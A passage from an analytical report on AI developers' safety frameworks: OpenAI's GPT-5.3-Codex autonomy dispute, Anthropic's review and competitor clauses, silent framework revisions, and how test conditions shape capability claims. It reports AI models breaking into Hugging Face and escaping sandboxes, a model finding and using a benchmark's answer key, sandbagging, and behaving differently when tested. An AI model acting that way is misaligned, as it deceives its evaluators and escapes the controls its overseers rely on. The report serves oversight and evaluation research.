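- whether it is part of the duty or only part of the explanation around it;
- which test and threshold show that a model meets it;
- who decides;
- the default, meaning what the developer must assume when the evidence is unclear.

All five mattered in a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

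### The autonomy condition in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a table with separate columns for capabilities, risks and safeguards. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column lists protection against misuse before external release. It also lists High-standard safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to stop a model from acting against OpenAI's intentions, for example by sabotaging research, while staff are using it.

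In the risk column, OpenAI explained that models able to bypass its sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine its control of all other risks. The safeguards column lacks the phrase about long-range autonomy. A separate table defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack.

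OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence yet that this model had such autonomy. It promised to make the condition explicit in later versions. OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of Codex, but acknowledged that this monitoring worked after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. So whether OpenAI had followed its framework depended largely on how one read three words in the risk column.

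Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported the arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group said OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Its spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy tests (tests of something related), and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

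The ambiguity existed before February. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a highly critical commentary on the April 2025 version, listed the misalignment safeguards as "probably" required at High cyber capability. A footnote added that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy. A careful reader could therefore have reached OpenAI's interpretation without knowing any test results.

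However, the framework's appendix supports the Midas Project's interpretation. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer can use to satisfy the misalignment standard. If the standard applied only to models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, no developer could make that claim about a model the standard covered. The entry makes sense if the standard applies to every model with High cyber capability and OpenAI can meet it by showing that the model cannot act alone.

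The two interpretations differ on the burden of proof. If autonomy is part of the trigger, OpenAI has no duty until somebody finds evidence of autonomy. If the lack of autonomy is a way to meet the standard, OpenAI must show that the model lacks it. The appendix calls for evaluations showing that the model "cannot act autonomously", which requires much more than finding no evidence that it can.

### Opposite defaults for cyber capability and autonomy

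OpenAI was uncertain about both the model's cyber capability and its autonomy, but it handled the uncertainty differently:

| | Cyber capability | Long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Three, each with a threshold | Proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line; no robust tests or thresholds |
| Finding | No definitive proof of High, but OpenAI could not rule it out | No evidence yet |
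| Default | Treat the model as High | Treat the model as not autonomous |
| Result | Misuse safeguards apply | Misalignment safeguards do not apply |

Under the cautious default, a model that might be High gets the same safeguards as one that certainly is. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The claim in the system card was less certain, but the difference did not change the company's duties.

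OpenAI had some reason to treat autonomy differently. The model had passed all three cyber thresholds, which was a reason to suspect it had high cyber capability, but OpenAI had not yet developed a threshold for autonomy. The lack of a test is a poor reason to assume that the model lacks the capability.

The evidence in the system card was mixed. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, observed the model making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI thought the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the security lab Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave it a sabotage score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, but used only short tasks. Apollo found low rates of covert deception, although the model sometimes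 deliberately underperformed on knowledge tests. These results neither establish nor rule out long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had used the same default as it did for cyber capability, the misalignment safeguards would probably have applied.

OpenAI's definitions also make the two conclusions hard to reconcile. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model with that ability would have most of what the definition of long-range autonomy requires. It could still fail to meet the definition if it could sustain only brief attacks or could not deceive people when an attack required it.

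The framework leaves the decision to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee), which appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group's participation. The board can reverse a decision. All of these people work for or oversee OpenAI, which also wrote the condition, chose the proxy tests and stood to avoid extra work if the model was not autonomous. Their judgment may still be right, but without a published threshold, outsiders have little basis for relying on it.

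### Why a conjunctive trigger fires less often

Under OpenAI's interpretation, the misalignment duty has a conjunctive trigger, which means it applies only if two or more conditions hold together. Such a trigger cannot be met more often than its rarest condition, because every model that meets all the conditions also meets each one. For two conditions, P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

Suppose 8 of a company's 20 models have High cyber capability and 5 have long-range autonomy. A duty that applies to any model with High cyber capability covers 8 models. A duty that applies only to models with both covers at most 5, and none if no model has both.

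Testing errors reduce the number further. Consider a model that really has both abilities, and suppose that the cyber test has an 80% chance of detecting the first. The chance that the duty applies depends on how the developer handles autonomy:

| Treatment of autonomy | Chance that the duty applies |
|---|---|
| Not part of the trigger | 80% |
| Tested, with an independent 80% chance of detection | 64% |
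| Not tested, and assumed absent | 0% |
| Not tested, and assumed present | 80% |

If nobody can test a condition and the default is that it does not hold, the duty never applies, however dangerous the model is.

A trigger that requires several conditions at once is still reasonable when the harm depends on all of them. A model that can escape a sandbox but loses track of its plan after a few steps could hardly sabotage research for months, so burdensome precautions against such sabotage would achieve little. OpenAI could have kept the autonomy condition and avoided most of the dispute by publishing a test and a threshold for it, or by treating the model as autonomous until it had both.

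### The Critical threshold and Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), the models reportedly operated independently for days. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose model family OpenAI already treated as High in cybersecurity. Both conditions for the misalignment safeguards now seemed to hold, even on OpenAI's interpretation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the model "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now".

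OpenAI gave a partial answer in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company explained that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that the monitoring would use computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the monitored models. The new rule depends on a model's general capability and its use of tools, so nobody has to establish long-range autonomy before it applies.

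Critics also asked whether the July models had reached the Critical threshold. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Johnston thought the July models met the threshold on a plain reading, but conceded that the wording was debatable. For instance, "all severity levels" might require flaws that give an attacker control of an operating system's core. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

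OpenAI used the cautious default for Astra, a newer model that had no part in the break-in. It could not rule out Critical capability, so it tightened its security controls, monitored all agentic uses of the model for misalignment and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it designated Astra Critical. By then, its experts had seen the model escape a hardened browser's sandbox and take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI treated unauthorized action by the model as a danger separate from misuse, both inside the company and after release.

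The Critical threshold had been in the framework since April 2025, so OpenAI did not adjust it to fit Astra's results. However, the framework does not describe the safeguards a Critical model needs. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified adequate ones. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it designated Astra under the old text. Within a few weeks, the company therefore both wrote the standard for Astra's safeguards and decided that Astra met it.

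It is also debatable whether OpenAI halted development as promised. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development. OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. A critic could point out that this was not a complete halt, and OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found the model to be Critical and that the framework lets work resume once the company has specified the safeguards. The framework requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but it does not specify whether work on a model that might already be Critical must stop.

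On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the July incident, which they called a "multi-day hacking intrusion". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cited a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company had asked the state to add to the law, including stronger protection throughout development against models that get around internal security controls. The disputed safeguards address much the same danger.

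### Outside review of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has a requirement that applies only when two conditions are both met. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers "highly capable" models, meaning those past the AI research threshold, and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether each condition is met.

The redaction condition sensibly requires a reviewer to see any important part of the argument that Anthropic withholds, since the public can check only what is published. But readers cannot tell how important a missing passage was. An outsider who saw both the full and redacted versions could confirm that the redactions were minor, which would take much less work than a full review.

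The capability condition is harder to defend. "This model has not crossed the threshold" is a ceiling claim that outsiders would want to check, but making the claim removes the duty to have it checked. If Anthropic is wrong, its error also cancels the review that might have revealed it. In November 2026, Anthropic stated both that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold and that the company considered the threshold met. A heavily redacted report on the model would need outside review if the rule follows the company's broader statement, but not if it follows the finding about the model.

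Other checks reduce the problem. METR, for example, worked from figures in the private version of the August 2026 report and published its doubts about Anthropic's finding. Anthropic also has a policy for reporting breaches of its framework. But an outside review that the company can decline gives less assurance than a compulsory one. Anthropic could make review compulsory whenever it cannot confidently rule out that a model has reached the threshold, or set an alert level below the threshold, as Google DeepMind does for its own tests.

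### Commitments that depend on competitors

Some conditions depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's framework has a clause on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

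*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change, quotes version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to develop one, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Under the previous version, Anthropic promised to pause training of sufficiently capable models until the required security was in place, whatever competitors did.

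If OpenAI is unsure what a competitor has done, its safeguards stay as they are, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay does not apply if it is unsure how close its competitors are. Clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up is also hard to get, because developers keep unreleased models secret. If two companies with Anthropic's clause had similarly capable models, neither would have to delay under it, however dangerous the models were.

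Anthropic said in its announcement, which Zhu quotes, that it made the change because it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments", and it described the risks that it believed the whole industry had to address together. A company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one, and a promise that it would abandon under pressure protects nobody. Anthropic also kept some mitigations that it plans to carry out regardless of what competitors do. These are good reasons for a weaker promise, but customers and regulators should know that it is weaker.

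Google DeepMind has moved in a similar direction. Zhu found that version 3.0 of its framework allowed the company to consider marginal risk relative to competitors when making deployment decisions, which version 2.0 had not. Such clauses can also make companies more candid. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed OpenAI's version partly because it could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its competitor.

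For a reviewer, the most useful part of OpenAI's clause is the public announcement it requires. Without that announcement, "our safeguards are sufficient" might mean that the safeguards had improved or that a competitor had made the world more dangerous. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges safeguards, and this step requires no announcement. A developer should therefore state in its claim whether competitors' conduct affected the decision.

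### How often developers announce their changes

A condition may be new even if it was in the framework before testing. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that its ASL-3 Security Standard must protect against. Anyone can check this in the redline (a copy with every change marked) that the company published for version 2.2 of its policy, dated 14 May. If Anthropic claimed to meet ASL-3 security after that date, the claim therefore covers fewer attackers than it would have before.

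Most revisions are harder to trace. Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of them, commitment by commitment. A commitment was any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". Zhu classed a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. The comparison produced 710 commitment instances, including newly added ones.

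Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction. The account might state the change fully, mention only the general type of commitment, or omit the change. The strict measure counts a change as unidentified unless the account gives its direction, while the lenient measure counts only omitted changes as unidentified.

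| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes unidentified, strict measure | 252 of 392 | 64% |
| Material changes unidentified, lenient measure | 118 of 392 | 30% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 230 of 306 | 75% |

The first two rows cover the eight pairs for which the developer published an account. The last row covers all twelve pairs, including four from xAI, which published no accounts. That row leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added. Weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up just under half of all material changes when those additions are included.

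On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings went unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers therefore seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe weakenings more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may focus on the improvements they worked on.

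For example, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for accelerating AI research. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress substantially, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 covered only a model that "has been used" to do so, and compared progress with unspecified "historical rates". In its announcement, the company described its capability levels as "sharpened". A model that could double the rate of progress but that nobody had yet used for this would have met the old definition but not the new one, so it became easier to claim that a model was below the threshold.

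Anthropic's Claude assisted with the study's first round of coding, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually. Other Claude models repeated the coding to test its reliability, but no other person coded the entries independently. Claude's role is a little awkward because the study assesses the policies of Anthropic and its competitors, but removing Anthropic's revisions only lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 67%.

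The strict figure is more reliable than the lenient one. Two other Claude models agreed closely with the final coding on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, but much less on whether the developer had announced a change, mainly because the line between a full and a partial announcement was hard to draw. When Zhu re-examined disputed entries, the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. However, counting sections of a framework instead of individual commitments reduces the strict figure to 49%.

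Redlines avoid much of this uncertainty. Anthropic has published them for five of its eight revisions. The largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, has no published redline, and 58 of its 86 material changes went unidentified on the strict measure. Zhu traced one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not fully identify two of them. Readers of a redline still have to judge which changes matter and whether each one strengthens or weakens the policy.

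Reviewers should also save a copy of the framework when they start work. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta's replacement file of March 2025 omitted the words "match or" from the description of the models covered, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the capabilities of existing frontier models rather than exceeding them. Two reviewers who both cited version 1.1 could have read different files and reached different conclusions about the same model.

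### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to reassess their frameworks at least once a year, include in each updated framework a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. Neither requires a list of every changed commitment. A developer could satisfy both with a general statement that it had made its safeguards "less prescriptive", and readers would have to find the changes themselves.

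Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. The changes in the study became no easier to identify after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The unidentified share was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones, but eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

A list would not show whether a developer had changed a condition to suit a particular model. SB 53's 30-day period lets a company revise its framework, release a model under the new text and publish the justification afterwards. It can also be unclear whether a condition has changed at all, as with OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex. If the autonomy condition was always part of the framework, the note only explained it and OpenAI had no modification to justify. Otherwise, the note came close to amending the framework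 in a report on the model it affected. Developers could avoid such disputes by publishing clarifications before testing or, if a model is already under assessment, by applying both interpretations and following the stricter one.

Reviewers must also check which document the law covers. Since 28 May 2026, OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 has been its *Frontier Governance Framework*, though the Preparedness Framework remains in use. The newer document has a cyber tier that closely follows the High threshold, but its section on safety mitigations requires only "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to an acceptable level, without assigning particular safeguards to particular tiers. A complaint like the Midas Project's would therefore be harder to base on that section.

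The new document also mentions the default that helped start the dispute. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, but it presents this as an example of past caution and does not promise to do the same for every threshold. A reviewer who wants to rely on that default should ask OpenAI to confirm it for each condition before testing begins.

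## Measuring how far the result depends on the test conditions

A condition can be in a framework from the start and still determine the result. Suppose a framework has always limited testers to 2 million tokens per task. The limit applies to every model, and nobody chose it to get a particular result. But if the latest model would cross the threshold with 20 million tokens, anyone relying on its "below high-risk" rating needs to know. To find out, testers have to rerun the test under different conditions.

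### Relaxing conditions one at a time, then together

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the test under the conditions in the claim.
2. Relax one condition and leave the others alone, then put it back and relax the next. Each relaxed setting should be one that customers or the relevant attackers could reach.
3. Relax the conditions in combination, because they can strengthen each other.
4. For every set-up, record the raw score, its confidence interval and whether it crosses the threshold.

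The company in the earlier example reported that its model solved 4 of 40 cyber tasks without tools, against a threshold of 12. Suppose an outside tester then tries three changes: adding the browser and code-running environment, allowing ten times as many tokens, and fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. These results are invented:

| Tools | More tokens | Fine-tuning | Tasks solved | 95% interval | Threshold crossed? |
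|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 4 | 4–23% | No |
| Yes | No | No | 9 | 12–38% | Unclear |
| No | Yes | No | 5 | 5–26% | No |
| No | No | Yes | 6 | 7–29% | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 7 | 9–32% | Unclear |
| Yes | No | Yes | 11 | 16–43% | Unclear |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20 | 35–65% | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23 | 42–71% | Yes |

"Unclear" means that the interval includes the threshold, 30% of the tasks. No single change raises the score to 12. Tools alone add five tasks and extra tokens alone add one, so adding these gains would predict 10 tasks with both. The model solves 20, because extra tokens are of little use until it has code to run. A tester who stopped after the fourth row would have missed the combined effect.

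Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of set-ups, so three conditions need 8 and nine would need 512. Testers can save work by starting with all the conditions relaxed. If the score is far below the threshold even then, the ceiling claim probably holds in the narrower set-ups too. If the score crosses the threshold, they can restore one condition at a time to see which matter. In the example, removing the tools or the extra tokens brings the score back below 12, but removing the fine-tuning does not.

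This shortcut can fail because relaxing a condition sometimes lowers a score. For instance, fine-tuning on one skill can damage another. The developer should therefore use the highest score from any set-up in the claim's scope, or the lowest if it is testing safeguards.

### Reporting scores and crossings instead of level differences

Suppose the framework assigns level 3 to scores from 30% and level 4 to scores from 60%. The company could summarise the table by saying that tools and extra tokens "raise the model by one level", but it could say the same of a rise from 11 tasks to 12. Because the levels are ordinal, a model that loses two levels without tools does not necessarily depend on tools more than a model that loses one. The company can safely report that a model crossed from one level to another, since that depends only on the order of the levels.

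Raw scores show how close a decision was, but differences and ratios between them can mislead. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold gain in time horizon does not always mean the same thing. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A report that extra tokens "multiplied the horizon by ten" should therefore give the horizons with and without the extra tokens.

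### Computing budget

The best evidence on any single condition concerns the number of tokens a model may use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and Irregular each ran part of their private cyber tests on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that success rates kept rising by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, and that newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

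AISI then ran larger tests in more fields. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. But on healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A budget large enough for one field may therefore be too small for another.

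The token budget can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. AISI estimated that, 80% of the time, the most capable models could complete cyber tasks about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours long with 50 million. These models would cross a hypothetical eight-hour threshold only with the larger budget. The exact figure of 14 hours is doubtful because AISI had reported in the spring that the longest task in this set was 12 hours.

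A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens a task needs rises with the time it would take a person. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Testers should therefore record whether each failed run ended because the model gave up or because it ran out of tokens, since only the first kind of failure is good evidence for a ceiling claim.

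A small fixed budget is still a good reference condition for ranking models. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI also found that without the limit, the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. To support a ceiling claim, however, testers need a budget large enough that the score has stopped rising. If the score is still rising when the test ends, AISI treats it as a lower bound. AISI is working on ways to identify the smallest budget that is large enough.

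The cost of a single run is a weak reason for a small token budget. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, runs cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The expense comes from running many tasks many times.

### Tools, scaffolds and further training

Researchers know less about how much the scaffold matters, because they tend to change it together with something else. AISI's long runs needed software that summarises earlier work when the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) fills up, because the model could not otherwise have made full use of the extra tokens. AISI said it could not separate the scaffold's effect from the model's ability, although different models gained different amounts from the same type of scaffold.

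*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) combined even more changes. Each run had 5 to 30 million tokens, automatic summaries and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. This is a sensible way to look for a model's best performance, but a developer whose claim depends on "one submission per task" would need extra runs in which only the number of submissions changed.

Developers also have some room to favour themselves when choosing a scaffold, because a company making a ceiling claim benefits from one that suits the model badly. METR chooses its scaffold and fixes technical faults on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model on a separate, larger set. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists four of the scaffolds METR considers, including the coding products sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer could follow the same routine and publish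 the practice scores of the scaffolds it rejected, so readers could see whether it picked the strongest.

Further training matters most when a company releases a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI simulated such an attacker by training one version on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to web browsing, and another on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. OpenAI reported that both versions performed worse overall than o3, a closed model it had already rated below High. This result contributed to its decision to release the weights.

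OpenAI's test was unusually demanding for a ceiling claim, since few attackers have its skill at training models. In biology, it also relaxed two conditions at once, training and browsing. But the conclusion depends partly on the earlier rating of o3. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, it could have underestimated the retrained models as well. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of comparison between models a relative capability assessment, and advises testers to use the same prompting techniques for both models and to check whether a low score comes from refusals.

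### Required reliability

A capability threshold often describes what a model can do without specifying how often it must succeed. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular fixes that rate in advance, for example at 10%. It plots the model's success rate against task difficulty and defines the model's capability level as the difficulty at which the curve crosses the fixed rate. Requiring 50% instead would give a lower level from the same curve.

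METR's time horizons work in a similar way. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the length of task that a model completes with probability p is

horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated h at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its figures put the 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β about 0.6.

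Now suppose a framework imposes extra duties on any model that "can complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours". The formula gives Opus 4.6 a success rate of about 56% on such tasks, so the result depends on the rate that the framework requires:

| Required success rate | Longest task at that rate | Eight-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 12 hours | Crossed |
| 80% | About 1 hour 10 minutes | Not crossed |
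| 90% | About 18 minutes | Not crossed |

A developer could truthfully write "cannot reliably complete eight-hour tasks" about a model that completes more than half of them.

The result at 80% is much more secure than the result at 50%. METR found that the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when it left out tasks with public solutions, and to 7 hours 38 minutes when it allowed for errors in the human times. Either change puts the model below the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would at most double under the other success curves that METR tried. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a large systematic error in the human times could change any horizon by a factor of 2.3. Even with both increases combined, the 80% horizon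 would stay under five and a half hours.

Older models show the same split at shorter time horizons. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, so a one-hour threshold would fall between the two results. METR's task set is no longer hard enough to measure the newest models precisely. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it last added a model to this series in May 2026. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure.

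A model's 50% horizon does not show how much an attacker would gain by retrying failed tasks. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help mainly with the mixed third, so the share of tasks completed at least once could hardly exceed two-thirds. If every attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. Testers should therefore report how the successes are spread across tasks as well as the average.

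### Being tested as a condition

All of these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) treat the test setting itself as a condition. Two of them had also worked on the NeurIPS proposal for a claim inventory.

They imagine giving a model the same task in two kinds of setting. One looks like a test and the other looks like ordinary use. If a behaviour occurs at the rate P_T in test-like settings and P_D in ordinary use, the evaluation differential is

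ED = P_T − P_D.

A negative differential means the behaviour is more common in use than in tests. The scoring rule must be the same in both settings, or the differential would partly measure the difference in scoring. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model could deceive people more often in use than in tests but write code equally well in both.

#### Why an average cannot reveal the differential

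Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models, each scored on an equal mixture of test-like and ordinary settings:

| | Rate in tests | Rate in use | Average | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The averages are identical, but the differentials are 100 points apart, so no one can work out the differential from the average alone. More runs would only estimate the same 50% more precisely. Most real tests provide even less information than this mixture. If every setting looks like a test, the score estimates only P_T, and P_D could be anything.

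#### Evidence that models recognise tests

Vishwarupe and colleagues take their evidence from reports by AI developers and AISI, which measured different things:

- In March 2026, Anthropic published an incident report about BrowseComp, a test of web research. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.
- Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into words. It found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one software benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.
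- Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that in one alignment test, the model said it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts.
- OpenAI and Apollo Research, in *Detecting and Reducing Scheming in AI Models*, changed how much a model reasoned about being tested. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they suppressed this reasoning and less common when they introduced it.

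The 26% and 9% figures show that models often represent or mention a test, but not that they behaved differently as a result, because nobody ran the same tasks in a setting that looked like ordinary use. The OpenAI and Apollo experiment is stronger evidence of an effect on behaviour, since the researchers changed the model's reasoning and its behaviour changed too. However, the experiment compared two versions of a test, and ordinary use may differ from both.

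Results can also differ between conditions when the model does not recognize that it is being tested. AISI measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and found a gap of 24 percentage points between messages phrased as questions and other messages. A test that contains only questions will be a poor predictor of sycophancy in a product whose users mostly make statements.

#### What happens to each kind of claim

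Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into four types according to what the differential does to them:

| Type | Typical claim | What a developer can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | "The model can find this flaw", or a bound in a safe direction | The claim, for the conditions tested |
| Degraded | "The model does this in 5% of conversations" | At most a range or a one-sided bound for ordinary use |
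| Inverted | "The rate in use is at most 10%", when the differential implies more | Only the result in tests |
| Undetermined | Any claim whose differential nobody can estimate | A weaker claim, with a note of the missing evidence |

A ceiling claim (that capability is no higher than measured) can hold outside the test if the test makes the dangerous behaviour more likely than ordinary use does. For example, testers might remove the safeguards and urge the model to continue whenever it gives up. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test, has the opposite effect. The model's true capability is then higher than measured, so the result may be a lower bound rather than an upper one.

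Their worked example concerns scheming, meaning covert behaviour against the developer's intentions. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that it schemes in at most 10% of cases in ordinary use. Suppose other evidence suggests a differential of −20 percentage points. Rearranging the definition gives

P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%,

which is two and a half times the limit. The claim is inverted even though the test result was half the limit.

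The 20-point differential is an assumption, so it helps to calculate how large the differential can be before the claim fails. The claim fails whenever ED is below P_T − 10%, which is −5 points here. A developer who measures 5% therefore has to show that being tested lowers the rate of scheming by no more than 5 points. If being tested can lower the rate by 20 points, no test result can support the claim, because even a measured rate of zero would be compatible with a rate of 20% in use.

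#### The TRACE audit

TRACE, short for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation, is a procedure for finding the differential and rewriting the claim to fit it. The auditor:

1. copies the claim word for word and identifies the behaviour, the scoring rule, any threshold, the model version and the intended use;
2. builds test-like and ordinary versions of the tasks, and asks people who don't know which is which to tell them apart;
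3. collects whatever evidence of recognition is available, such as the model's behaviour, its statements and, if the developer allows access, its internal activity;
4. runs the tasks again in the ordinary settings, estimates the differential, and removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which of them change it;
5. prints the original claim beside a restricted one, with the reason for the restriction.

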